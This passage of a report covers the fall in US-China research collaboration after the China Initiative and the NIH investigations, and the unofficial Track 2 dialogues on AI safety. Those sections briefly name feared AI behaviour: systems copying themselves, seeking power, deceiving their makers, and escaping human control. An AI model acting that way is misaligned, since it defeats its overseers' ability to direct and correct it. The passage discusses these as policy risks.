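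The Quincy Institute reports that joint US-China papers fell by nearly 20 percent between 2017 and 2024, while joint US-EU papers rose by 21 percent and joint US-India papers nearly doubled. The decline therefore reflects a change specific to US-China collaboration, rather than a general American withdrawal from foreign work. Politics may have caused it, but China may also have come to need less help from the United States, the partner it had relied on most.

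### The China Initiative, 2018 to 2022

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to stop economic espionage. *The China Initiative must end* (Thorp, 2022) reports that Attorney General Jeff Sessions named universities and research institutions among the places under threat. Yet *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) points out that only a small share of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Many concerned "research integrity," which usually meant that a scientist had taken federal money without disclosing a Chinese post or income.

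Counts of the cases depend on whom they include. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) puts the total at 77. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) counts about 150 academic scientists under open investigation, of whom prosecutors charged about two dozen.

The best-known defendant was Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT. After his arrest in January 2021, his laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. Prosecutors dropped the charges a year later. Physics World reports that most of the cases against scientists of Chinese descent ended in acquittals or hung juries, though that description omits dismissals like Chen's. The government won some cases. In December 2021, a jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, who is not of Chinese descent, of lying about his paid work for a Chinese university.

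The department ended the program on February 23, 2022, acknowledging a perception that it treated people of Chinese origin as disloyal. The department continued investigating and, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*, replaced the program with a broader strategy against threats from foreign states. In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to create a similar program under another name, but it never became law. House appropriators again called for the program's return in 2025.

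The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, ran a separate campaign. In August 2018 its director wrote to universities about undisclosed foreign funding, and the agency then asked them to look into individual scientists. By July 2021 the known cases involved 214 scientists at 93 or more institutions, and 90 percent of the cases concerned money or activities in China, according to *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024). Some of the scientists lost their grants or jobs, but few faced criminal investigation.

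### How a comparison group helps

Economists can't observe what would have happened in 2018 without the investigations, so they look for a natural experiment, an event that affects one group of people and mostly spares a similar one. They then compare how the two groups changed, a method called difference-in-differences. The figures below are invented.

| Average papers per scientist per year | Before 2018 | After 2018 | Change |
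|---|---|---|---|
| US scientists with Chinese co-authors | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| US scientists with other foreign co-authors | 8 | 8.5 | +0.5 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −1.5 |

If scientists with Chinese co-authors had followed the same trend as the comparison group, they would have published 10.5 papers after 2018. They published 9, so the estimated effect is a loss of 1.5 papers, or about 14 percent. Comparing the groups only after 2018 would miss this loss, because scientists with Chinese co-authors published more than the comparison group both before and after.

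The estimate depends on the assumption that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the event. Researchers test this by checking whether the groups' trends were parallel in earlier years. A shock that affects both groups equally, such as a closed campus, cancels out. The pandemic cancels out only in part, because China's borders stayed closed longer than those of most other countries. If the investigations also frightened scientists in the comparison group, the method understates the damage.

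### American scientists with Chinese co-authors

Jia and colleagues applied this method to life scientists who led research projects in the United States. They compared 35,140 who had published with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014 to 78,086 whose foreign co-authors all worked elsewhere. From 2019 to 2021, the first group published only 2.1 percent fewer medical and life-science papers than expected from the second group's record, but their papers received about 10 percent fewer citations. The gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic could have caused it. Jia and colleagues could not tell whether the papers had become weaker or other scientists had become reluctant to cite them.

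Most of this loss must have fallen on scientists the NIH never investigated. Even if all 214 known cases were in the sample, they would make up 0.6 percent of the scientists with Chinese co-authors. The losses were also no larger at universities with publicly reported investigations than at others. This fits a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful contact for fear of suspicion or punishment.

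Interviews with 12 scientists support this reading. Two had lost their NIH funding for several years. Others had no case against them but felt they had to choose between federal grants and their Chinese colleagues, because any paperwork mistake might bring an investigation. Giving up those colleagues also meant losing access to equipment in China and a source of good graduate students.

How much of this applies to AI is uncertain. The NIH pays for little AI research outside medicine, so most AI laboratories did not face the same direct threat. Jia and colleagues found larger citation losses in fields where joint US-China papers were more common. Fields with a joint share 4 percentage points higher had losses about 6 points larger. Losses were also larger in fields that relied more on NIH money. AI has many joint papers, which would suggest larger losses, but little NIH money, which would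 suggest smaller ones.

A study of federal grants is more relevant to AI because it covers engineering and computing as well as the other sciences. In *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) matched 6,926 US scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013 to 13,685 whose foreign co-authors worked in other countries. After 2018, the scientists with Chinese ties received 17.5 percent less federal funding a year than expected from the comparison group. The data cover awards but not applications, so the drop could come from agencies turning these scientists down or from scientists no longer applying.

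Many of them also changed subject. Chen, for instance, moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. Li, Ma and colleagues measured such moves by comparing the journals cited in a scientist's new papers with those cited in earlier work. On average, scientists who moved further lost less funding. But in the fields with the highest exit rates, such as nanotechnology and digital hardware, moving was associated with even larger losses.

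By the end of 2021, 92 percent of the scientists with Chinese ties were still publishing, against 95 percent of the comparison group. Exits, defined as publishing nothing for three years, were concentrated in engineering and computing and in mathematics and the physical sciences. For AI this is suggestive but ambiguous, because a machine learning professor who joined a secretive company would be counted the same way as one who gave up research out of fear. The comparison group would not correct for this if companies recruited more heavily among scientists with Chinese ties, as they may have in machine learning.

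### Chinese scientists with American co-authors

The most direct estimate of lost joint work comes from Aghion and colleagues, who followed two groups of researchers in China from 2013 to 2021. The first group was 23,662 researchers who had relied heavily on American co-authors and had no European ones. The second was 17,858 who had relied on Europeans and had no American ones. After 2018, the first group's joint work with Americans fell by about 7 percent relative to the second group's joint work with Europeans, and by 14 percent in the most cited journals.

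The chance of publishing with a new or recent American co-author fell by 7 percent, while the chance of publishing with a long-standing one rose slightly. This agrees with Wagner's suggestion that researchers give up their weaker ties first. The effect on joint papers could grow for years, because collaborations that never began in 2019 would have produced papers well into the 2020s.

The Chinese researchers replaced their American co-authors with less cited ones from outside the United States. Their total output hardly changed, but citations to it fell by 6 percent and the number of papers they published in leading journals fell by 9 percent. Aghion and colleagues estimate that China as a whole lost about 20 percent of its papers in top journals. That figure is much less certain, because it assumes that losing an American co-author hurt everyone as much as it hurt the researchers most dependent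 on Americans. Aghion and colleagues also acknowledge that Moxin Li and Yang Wang found a considerably smaller effect using a similar design.

Aghion and colleagues attribute the losses to the China Initiative, but their method measures the combined effect of all American restrictions that began in 2018, including the NIH investigations. It cannot isolate the effect of the initiative's prosecutions.

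The results cover 16 fields, including computer science, but the effects were strongest in physics, chemistry and the life sciences. Losses were generally larger in fields where American papers dominated the citations, which would make AI vulnerable. But the quality measure is based on journal rankings, so a Chinese group that lost its American partner on a NeurIPS conference paper might not appear in the quality results.

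### Students and citations

Flynn and colleagues asked whether tension could affect joint work before any formal policy. They treated 2016, the year Donald Trump was first elected, as the starting point and stopped at 2019, which keeps the pandemic out of the results. Their data cover 11 groups of sciences, including computing.

| Outcome | Comparison | Change after 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnically Chinese students entering US doctoral programs | Other doctoral students | Down 15% |
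| Ethnically Chinese graduates taking a first job in the US | Other graduates of US universities | Down 4% |
| References to US papers in papers from China | References to British papers | Down 1.4 percentage points |
| References to Chinese papers in US papers | References to Chinese papers in British papers | No clear change |
| Papers by ethnically Chinese researchers in the US | Matched researchers in the US | Down 8% |

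The strongest evidence that fear reduced research output comes from people with no professional connection to China. Ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States who had no Chinese co-authors, grants or former addresses, and who did not cite Chinese work, had about as large a drop in output as those with such ties. Output also fell, by about 5.5 percent, among researchers with a Chinese surname and a non-Chinese first name, many of whom were probably born in America. Losing partners in China cannot easily explain either result.

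The starting date is harder to defend. Students who began a doctorate in autumn 2016 had mostly applied by early that year, well before the election, and most papers published that year also reported earlier work. Something other than Trump's presidency probably began the decline, even if politics later deepened it. China's improving universities do not seem to explain it, because Flynn and colleagues found that enrolment there did not rise and that the missing students went to other English-speaking countries.

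Flynn and colleagues also found that Chinese researchers who relied on American science, as defined by whom they cited, did not become significantly less productive. This seems to conflict with Aghion and colleagues, but anyone can read and cite an American paper, whereas an American co-author contributes ideas, data and sometimes laboratory space. Together, the two results suggest that losing a co-author does more harm than losing contact with the literature.

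### What scientists reported

Xie and colleagues surveyed scientists of Chinese origin at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022 and received 1,304 responses. No national list of such scientists exists, so they used a convenience sample, which has no response rate to indicate how well it represents the whole group. They warn that frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer and that the results probably exaggerate the program's impact. The survey ran while the Chen case was in the news.

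| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Find it harder to recruit top international students than five years earlier | 86% |
| Do not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Worry about collaborating with China | 65% |
| Have thought about leaving the US | 61% |
| Wish to avoid applying for federal grants (among past recipients) | 45% |
| Are afraid to conduct research | 42% |
| Feel unwelcome in the US | 35% |

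Among the 445 people who intended to avoid federal grants, 84 percent feared legal liability for a mistake on a form, and 66 percent worried that Chinese collaborators would bring them under suspicion. Asked why they felt unsafe, respondents cited anti-Asian hate and violence (65 percent) almost as often as government investigations (67 percent).

Computer scientists may have been more worried than most. *Recent insights into the impact of geopolitical tensions* (2024) cites the survey as showing that they felt the least secure and welcome of any group. Xie and colleagues reported computer science and engineering together, and found that faculty in these fields were much more likely to consider avoiding federal grants. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for fear of doing research.

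In a 2021 survey of 1,949 scientists at leading US universities, cited by Aghion and colleagues, 16 percent of those who had recently done research involving China said they had actually ended or suspended a collaboration early. The most common reason, given by 61 percent, was a wish to keep their distance from Chinese partners because of the China Initiative.

Departures of China-born scientists from the United States also rose after 2018, by 75 percent according to Stanford SCCEI, a research center on China's economy. But Xie and colleagues found that returns to China had already multiplied several times before then, so the investigations sped up an existing trend. AI may differ from other fields, since most of the leading AI researchers Sheehan and Zhuang traced had stayed in the United States.

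A later survey, published by the Migration Policy Institute, found Chinese science and engineering students in the United States about evenly split on whether they planned to stay or return. ICAS, a Washington think tank, calls this a striking reversal from an earlier 87 percent stay rate. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the older figure counts doctoral graduates who actually stayed, while the new one reflects students' stated plans.

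AI researchers' testimony is more recent but anecdotal. In 2026 Ren Mengye of New York University told The Wire China that "the chilling effect is real" and that colleagues worried about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. A computer science professor at a leading public university said he was careful about contact with Chinese colleagues, although all his research was public. He also said his university now struggled to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University, which could be due to fear or to good doctoral places in Beijing.

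### The case for research security

The low number of espionage convictions does not settle whether the government was right to worry, because much of what concerns security officials is legal. An American professor who trains a visiting student from a Chinese military university breaks no law, even if the student later works on weapons. The same image-recognition method can find crops or missile launchers in a satellite photograph, and people learn more about it by working with its inventors than by reading their paper.

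Disclosure also matters because a funding agency cannot judge whether a scientist has a conflict of interest without knowing that a foreign government is paying them too. The NIH cases and Lieber's conviction show that some scientists hid such ties. China had also set up programs, such as Thousand Talents, to bring researchers and their expertise back from abroad. Flynn and colleagues, who document the harm done by US policy, acknowledge that many of the measures responded to forced technology transfer and corporate espionage.

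The House committee on the Chinese Communist Party made the broadest case against joint research in a September 2024 report, arguing that US taxpayers were helping a rival's military. It identified nearly 9,000 papers that drew on US defense or intelligence funding and had co-authors at Chinese institutions. More than 2,000 of them involved institutions in China's defense research and industrial base.

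Critics reply that the number of papers doesn't measure harm, because most of this research was meant for publication and China could have read it anyway. Thorp, the editor of the *Science* journals, found very little evidence that the China Initiative had uncovered any real transfer of trade secrets. The Quincy Institute adds that the United States loses insight into Chinese laboratories when joint work stops, which matters more now that China leads in some fields. *Pandora's Box* reports that Monica Bertagnolli, then director of the NIH, later acknowledged that government actions had created "a difficult climate" for Asian American researchers.

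The security argument is strongest for disclosure rules and for limits on named military institutions. It does little to justify the losses among life scientists with ordinary university partners, and it does not justify the losses among researchers with no link to China.

Limits on US research funding are getting broader. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 already kept federal research money from members of foreign talent programs that the government considers malign. In April 2025 the NIH cut off Chinese institutions' access to its restricted databases, and in May it stopped issuing new grants that pass money to partners in any foreign country until it had a new tracking system. That September, the House version of the annual defense bill would have denied federal science funding to researchers with recent ties, including co-authorship, to a wide range of Chinese institutions. After universities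 objected, Congress left the clause out of the final law. The Pentagon's wider blacklist of Chinese universities also gives American laboratories that want defense money a reason to avoid those universities.

None of the causal studies measures the effects of these conditions, because their data end between 2019 and 2023.

### Which causes apply to AI

| Possible cause | Science in general | AI |
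|---|---|---|
| Investigations and the fear they caused | Shown to reduce joint work, funding and citations | Plausible, with support from surveys and testimony |
| Visa rules | Plausible; Chinese enrolment fell before most of the rules | Plausible |
| The pandemic | Did not start the decline but probably deepened it | Plausible, but not separately measured |
| China's growing ability to work alone | Plausible, since the relative decline began before 2018 | Plausible, with support from conference authorship |
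| Commercial secrecy | Untested | Untested |

The one striking figure on AI itself should be treated with caution. The Quincy Institute found that joint US-China papers on "advanced neural network applications" fell by 54 percent over a decade, and it attributes such declines to security concerns and Chinese industrial policy. But joint papers on a water treatment method, which few people consider a security concern, fell by 46 percent over the same period. Some of the decline in neural network papers may also reflect changing research interests, because many researchers who would once have written about neural network applications now write about language models, which a database may classify separately.

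A proper test for AI could follow Chinese AI researchers who had American co-authors before 2018 and compare them with those who had European ones, as Aghion and colleagues did. It would use conference papers and continue to 2025. Separating university researchers from company researchers would also give a first indication of how much secrecy matters. If company researchers lost American and European partners at the same rate while university researchers lost mainly American ones, secrecy would be the more likely cause in companies and politics in universities.

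## Participants' accounts: the unofficial dialogues on AI safety

Unofficial talks between Americans and Chinese about AI risks grew in number as joint research weakened. The longest-running series devoted to AI began in October 2019, about a year after US agencies started investigating scientists with Chinese connections. The two governments held no formal talks on AI between May 2024 and at least May 2026, so for two years people from both countries discussed the subject face to face mainly at these unofficial meetings.

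### How a Track 2 dialogue works

A Track 2 dialogue usually has a host institution in each country. The hosts agree on a subject, and each chooses a delegation. Foundations often fund the talks. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, holds talks with Tsinghua University, and its *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* names the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy, as funders. The two teams meet in neutral countries, which also means the Chinese delegates don't need American visas.

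*The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a report by the Beijing-based AI safety organization Concordia AI, found that participants in unofficial AI safety dialogues were mainly foreign policy and military experts. Scientists, company staff and specialists in biological or cyber security were less common, although many of the risks discussed fall in their fields.

Delegates speak more freely if nobody can quote them. Many meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Others are fully off the record. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI center, said the purpose is to have discussions that governments "might not be able to have" officially (Vincent 2024, *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*).

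Results reach governments through private briefings, published papers and delegates who have former colleagues in office. If a retired official proposes an emergency phone line for AI accidents, Beijing or Washington can reject the idea as unofficial or have its diplomats present it as their own. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast conversation between two American participants, R. David Edelman calls this "total deniability" and counts it among the format's strengths. This deniability also makes influence very hard to trace. Serving officials attend Track 1.5 talks, so governments hear the ideas directly but find it harder to disown them.

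| Dialogue | Began | Hosts | Meetings | Written results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and national security | October 2019 | Brookings and Tsinghua University | 14 rounds by February 2026 | Two parallel glossaries, collections of signed essays |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | October 2023 | A group of senior AI scientists | Near Oxford, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, 2023–2025 | A joint statement from each |
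| Digital economy | About 2018, if the rounds were annual | National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and the China-U.S. Green Fund | Eighth round in Beijing, October 2025 | A consensus text |
| China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue | 2023 | Chinese bodies, with the Asia Society taking part | Third round in Beijing, August 2026 | Proposals on several subjects, including technology |

### Brookings and Tsinghua

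Brookings' partner in the dialogue is Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) count 14 rounds of the dialogue since October 2019. The teams met by video during the pandemic and later in Munich, Bali and Dubai. More than 30 people took part in Bali in June 2024, and more than 40 in Munich in February 2026. Participants have included Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs.

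The early rounds concerned weapons. According to Brookings, by the spring of 2024 participants shared the view that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and operate under human oversight, and that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed the nuclear principle that November. The United States had already committed in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions, so at most the dialogue may have helped show Washington that Beijing would accept the same principle.

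Later rounds dealt more directly with AI safety. In Dubai in November 2025, the delegates discussed a framework for sorting AI risks into tiers, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The subjects in Munich three months later included misuse by non-state actors, AI's effects on nuclear and biological security, and ways to keep AI systems from escaping human control (Tsinghua CISS, *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on AI*, 2026).

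Much of the work has gone into defining terms. The delegates found early on that without common definitions they could not tell exactly what the other side meant, according to the introduction to a public event on the dialogue (Brookings, 2025). Each team now writes its own definitions, and the two teams compare them rather than negotiate a single definition for each term. In February 2025, for example, the teams put forward 20 terms for AI risks and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The result is two glossaries, although China Daily calls it a "shared glossary," and neither government has endorsed either one.

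The differences can matter even for ordinary words. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) divides weapons into offensive and defensive. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) divides them into lethal and non-lethal and does not define "offensive." A promise to keep AI out of offensive weapons would therefore have a basis only in the Chinese text. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua participant, told China Daily that the value lies in "understanding why we define things differently."

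Some of the American definitions in the Brookings glossary are surprising. "Existential risk" usually means a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future, but the glossary also includes any event that would make half of the world's infrastructure unusable at once, even temporarily. A week-long global power failure that killed few people could qualify. The glossary defines "loss of control" more conventionally, as a situation in which humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system. That definition was online by early 2026, yet the delegates were still clarifying the term in Munich that February. This is slow progress for a field in which new models appear every few months, although the disagreement may be about substance.

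The dialogue's 2026 report *AI risks from non-state actors* (Brookings) consists of four signed essays, two by Americans and two by Chinese delegates. The last three respond to the first. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) overstates the report by calling it a common understanding of the risks.

Kyle Chan of Brookings opens with three proposals. The two countries could agree on guidelines for what AI models must refuse to do, so that a terrorist blocked by one country's models cannot turn to the other's. They could share information about people who have tried to misuse models. They could also set up emergency channels, in case a third party attacks one country and makes the attack appear to come from the other.

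The respondents accept the problem but disagree on the remedy. Michael O'Hanlon, also of Brookings, doubts that such measures will be enough while the major powers deploy advanced technology against each other, and notes that laboratories and computers are much harder to inspect than nuclear sites. Qi Haotian wants to start with small, separate steps and warns against rules that would widen the technology gap between rich and poor countries. Zheng Lefeng thinks cooperation between two countries is not enough for a technology that anyone can copy, and would extend it through the United Nations. Both Chinese authors want to limit access to the most dangerous uses without restricting the spread of AI in general, which is close to Beijing's official position. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, an earlier Brookings publication, also came from members of both delegations.

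The format shows disagreements that a joint text tends to hide. It also meant that American and Chinese delegates did not have to agree on any sentence.

### The scientists' statements

Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are asked to endorse a joint statement. Four senior computer scientists convened the first meetings: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. Bengio works in Canada and other signatories work in Europe, so the dialogue is between China and the West rather than between China and the United States. Of the main dialogue series, only IDAIS is led by people who build or study AI systems.

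Each meeting has ended with a public statement:

- **Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023.** Governments should require developers to register models above a certain capability level and submit to independent audits. Leading developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budget on safety.
- **Beijing, March 2024.** No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about its abilities.
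- **Venice, September 2024.** Countries should agree on how to respond to AI emergencies. Developers should have to show that their models will not cross red lines, and new funds should support research on verifying such claims.
- **Shanghai, July 2025.** Developers should provide safety assurances before deployment, countries should set red lines whose observance others can verify, and researchers should work on systems that are safe by design.

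These demands are far more specific than anything the two governments have agreed on. The signatories could be this specific because they spoke only for themselves. Staff from Chinese companies attended the Beijing meeting, and *Topics for Track IIs*, a paper from the Washington research institute IAPS, notes that some of the statement's signatories came from companies. But an employee's signature doesn't bind the employer, and none of the statements includes a way to check whether a company complies.

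*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, credits the Ditchley and Beijing meetings with informing later official negotiations. This is plausible, since officials also adopted the language of red lines, but that language was widely used by then and could have come from many sources.

### A consensus text that nobody signed

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a New York nonprofit, co-hosts a dialogue on the digital economy that covers subjects including AI, chips, and mobile networks. Its eighth round met off the record in Beijing from October 28 to 31, 2025, ending the day after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan. The resulting document, the National Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025), is labeled a consensus agreement and is the most detailed bilateral text any of these dialogues has published.

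The delegates agreed that full decoupling would be "unbearable," that AI creates risks no country can handle alone, and that high-level negotiation is the way to reduce tension. They also asked Washington to ease visas for Chinese scholars attending conferences on AI and semiconductors. The recommendations on AI safety are concrete in places, but each leaves an important question open.

| What the delegates recommended | What they left open |
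|---|---|
| Neither country should launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centers or critical infrastructure | Whether spying counts as an attack, and how to establish who was responsible |
| Both should promote "AI safety red lines" at the UN and elsewhere | What the red lines are |
| The governments should hold talks on compatible methods for testing AI models | Which dangers to test for, and who would see the results |
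| Leading laboratories and safety experts should hold a high-level dialogue on loss of control | Which laboratories, and how to protect the talks from political pressure |
| Both should consider joint AI research in healthcare, biotechnology and green technology | How to exclude dangerous biology |

The last recommendation is in some tension with the Brookings dialogue. The consensus text treats biotechnology as a field with few national security concerns, but Chan's essay describes biological weapons as a particularly serious danger and some biological design tools as especially high-risk. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, takes part in both dialogues.

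The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and the delegates acknowledged that it does not match American usage. Someone who promises to promote AI *anquan* could mean preventing a model from deceiving its users or keeping politically sensitive content off the internet. The delegates asked both countries to look for common ground on the concepts but did not propose a definition.

The text is unsigned and ends with a list of 16 Chinese and 8 American delegates. Xu Lin, the chairman of the China-U.S. Green Fund, led the Chinese side, and Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former US director of national intelligence, led the American side. Readers cannot tell from the list, or from phrases such as "both sides agreed", whether anyone objected. None of the Americans worked for a leading AI developer, although the text includes a request that such companies take part in talks on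 loss of control. The hosts also finished the text after the delegates went home. It is dated October 2025, but it mentions a deal over the video app TikTok that came after the meeting.

### Channels with thinner records

The Track 1.5 dialogue that involves the Asia Society, another New York nonprofit, is known mainly from Chinese state media. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), which relies on the state broadcaster CCTV, reports that the third round took place in Beijing on August 25, 2026. Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks took part. A channel that included officials was therefore open shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. AI was on the agenda with trade and political trust, but the summary does not mention safety, so it is unclear whether participants discussed how to prevent AI accidents.

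Another Track 2 series deals specifically with AI. The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs, a body close to China's Foreign Ministry, held its third meeting with American counterparts by video on February 28, 2025. According to *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2025), the Chinese delegation included Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, and Jiang Xiaojuan, a former deputy secretary-general of the State Council. Vincent's article for the defense news site DefenseScoop describes a May 2024 meeting in Thailand between experts with close ties to their governments, held during or just after the week of the official talks in Geneva.

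The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had also met experts from Tsinghua and other state-backed Chinese institutions, at two confidential meetings in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation firm, arranged the meetings. The newspaper relied on people who had been present, and the meetings produced no public statement. There may be other confidential meetings that counts of dialogues miss.

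### How many dialogues there are

In September 2026 Kimmel, a former US diplomat, wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk that Concordia AI counts 12 Track 2 dialogues on AI between China and the West. Kimmel did not list them or say how many are between China and the United States.

The method probably follows Concordia AI's 2024 report, which used the organization's own database of Track 1.5 and Track 2 dialogues between China and Western countries. The report found eight dialogues since 2022 that focused on AI. Only two, including IDAIS, were mainly about the safety of the most advanced models. Concordia AI put the number of US-China dialogues on all subjects at 40 or more.

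Some of the 12 dialogues, up from eight, may no longer be active. If Concordia AI still counts every dialogue held since 2022, the total can only rise, because it includes those that have stopped meeting. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) also noted an increase in Track 2 dialogues. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) argues that cooperation on AI governance research intensified after policy cooperation broke down. The number of dialogues cannot establish that, because it doesn't measure how often each one meets or what it achieves.

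Public records establish only a minimum for how many of the 12 dialogues are between the US and China. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue and the foreign affairs institute's series are both bilateral and focused on AI. The Thailand meeting makes three if it belonged to a separate series. Adding the digital economy and Asia Society dialogues gives five, but AI is only one of their subjects and Concordia AI may not have counted them. IDAIS includes several Western countries, and CISS runs a separate dialogue with Europeans that has reached its fifth round. The number of US-China channels on AI safety is therefore almost certainly below 12, and perhaps six or fewer.

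The dialogues also share members. Xiao Qian, for example, belongs to two of them, and many other people probably do too, since the field is small. This overlap makes the 12 dialogues easier to disrupt, because a travel ban on a few dozen people could weaken most of them at once.

### What participants' accounts can establish

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who organized or took part in the meetings. They have reasons to describe the talks as useful, including the need to raise money for the next round. CISS announced that its 13th round was "successfully held," and the foreign affairs institute used almost the same words for its own meeting. Even the practical advice comes from supporters. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organizers, draws partly on its authors' own experience of such events.

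Hosts seldom publish a report on a dialogue that ended after one bad meeting, so the public record is skewed toward dialogues that lasted. Admissions of difficulty therefore deserve more weight than announcements of success. Ryan Hass of Brookings acknowledged in 2026 that in some rounds it had felt as though "no progress is being made," and that useful results came in occasional jumps.

The dates, places, subjects and published texts are fairly reliable, because both hosts report them and either could correct the other. Claims of influence are much weaker. MacCarthy and Schonander credit the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue with helping to prepare for the official talks in Geneva in 2024. But Hass called those talks "shambolic" and said that the two governments had arrived with different expectations about the agenda. If the dialogue did help, it did not help with the part of the preparation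 that Hass considers most important. Better evidence would be a proposal that appeared first in a dialogue and later in an official text, with a briefing note or an official's testimony linking the two, but no such case is public.

Chinese participants' ties to the state also make their accounts harder to interpret. Fu Ying served as vice minister, ambassador to three countries and head of the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature before becoming the founding chair of CISS, according to her biography in *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also describes how close Fu, Andrew Yao and the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan are to the Chinese state. American delegations include former officials too, but Kahl and Blair can publicly criticize their government at little risk.

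Statements by an expert who depends on the state's goodwill are weak evidence of independent opinion in China but better evidence of what Beijing will tolerate. Xiao may be sincere in writing that experts on both sides share similar concerns about where AI is heading. At the least, the statement shows that a senior scholar at a leading state university can say so openly. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, published in Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, makes a similar distinction, describing such views as separate from official policy but influential in the debate inside China.

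### Cheap talk or influence

One criticism from sceptics is that the talks require nothing of either side. They argue that delegates can endorse human control of AI because they control no AI systems, and that a government can cite the meetings as evidence of responsibility while changing nothing. Kimmel reports that some American policy makers think China has little incentive to concede anything in direct talks and gains time from long ones. That argument concerns official negotiations, but it applies at least as well to unofficial ones, which cannot produce a binding commitment.

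The other charge is that Beijing uses the talks to influence American opinion. The digital economy text offers some support for this. The delegates proposed a process for removing companies from US control lists, narrower limits on chip exports, and pilot programs for Chinese robots in American factories, all of which China would welcome. They also asked for faster clearance of rare earths, which the United States wants, and for respect for intellectual property. The balance of the text could also reflect the interests of the American delegates, several of whom came from companies, consultancies or trade groups that benefit from open markets. IAPS raises the separate risk that a delegate gives away sensitive information.

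Tsinghua CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), a podcast with Chinese participants, devotes a segment to a charge that participants have often heard, that Track 2 is "merely talking." Edelman answers that the talks produce ideas rather than policy. Officials rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion on one subject, and they can ignore whatever they don't like. Edelman and Hass add that the dialogue has never depended on trust, only on a shared interest in avoiding a war neither side intends.

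A commentary on China-US Focus, a website published by a Hong Kong foundation, offers another defense of the unofficial dialogues. It argues that government meetings on AI tend to stall over American sanctions and that unofficial ones should take up more of the work. The argument has some force, because a scholar at Tsinghua cannot retaliate against chip controls and has less reason to spend a meeting on them. But chip controls took up much of the digital economy text, so unofficial delegates do not always avoid such grievances.

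The first charge is accurate about commitments, since none of these dialogues has bound a government or a company to do anything. It is less convincing about information, because learning that the other side uses "loss of control" differently has some value even without a commitment. The charge of influence is harder to judge without minutes of the meetings, but separate texts such as the two glossaries leave less room for it than a joint list of recommendations.

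Participants may still be too hopeful about what governments will do with their ideas. Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had joined government talks with China, and six people involved in Track 2 work on AI safety, to rate 12 possible subjects for official talks. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials considered only two subjects more likely than not to yield a productive dialogue: nuclear risk and the use of AI to fix flaws in open-source software. The Track 2 group was more optimistic about almost every subject. With only 13 respondents, all Kimmel's contacts or referrals, the survey can only suggest a difference between the groups, but experience of failed negotiations would likely make former officials less optimistic.

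Some participants acknowledge the limits of unofficial dialogue. At a Brookings event in October 2026, Chan said official talks matter because they show a "green light from the top" in China (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026). Without that signal, a Chinese laboratory has little reason to risk sharing information about an accident with Americans, even if its scientists have attended many conferences.

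## Official statements: government talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

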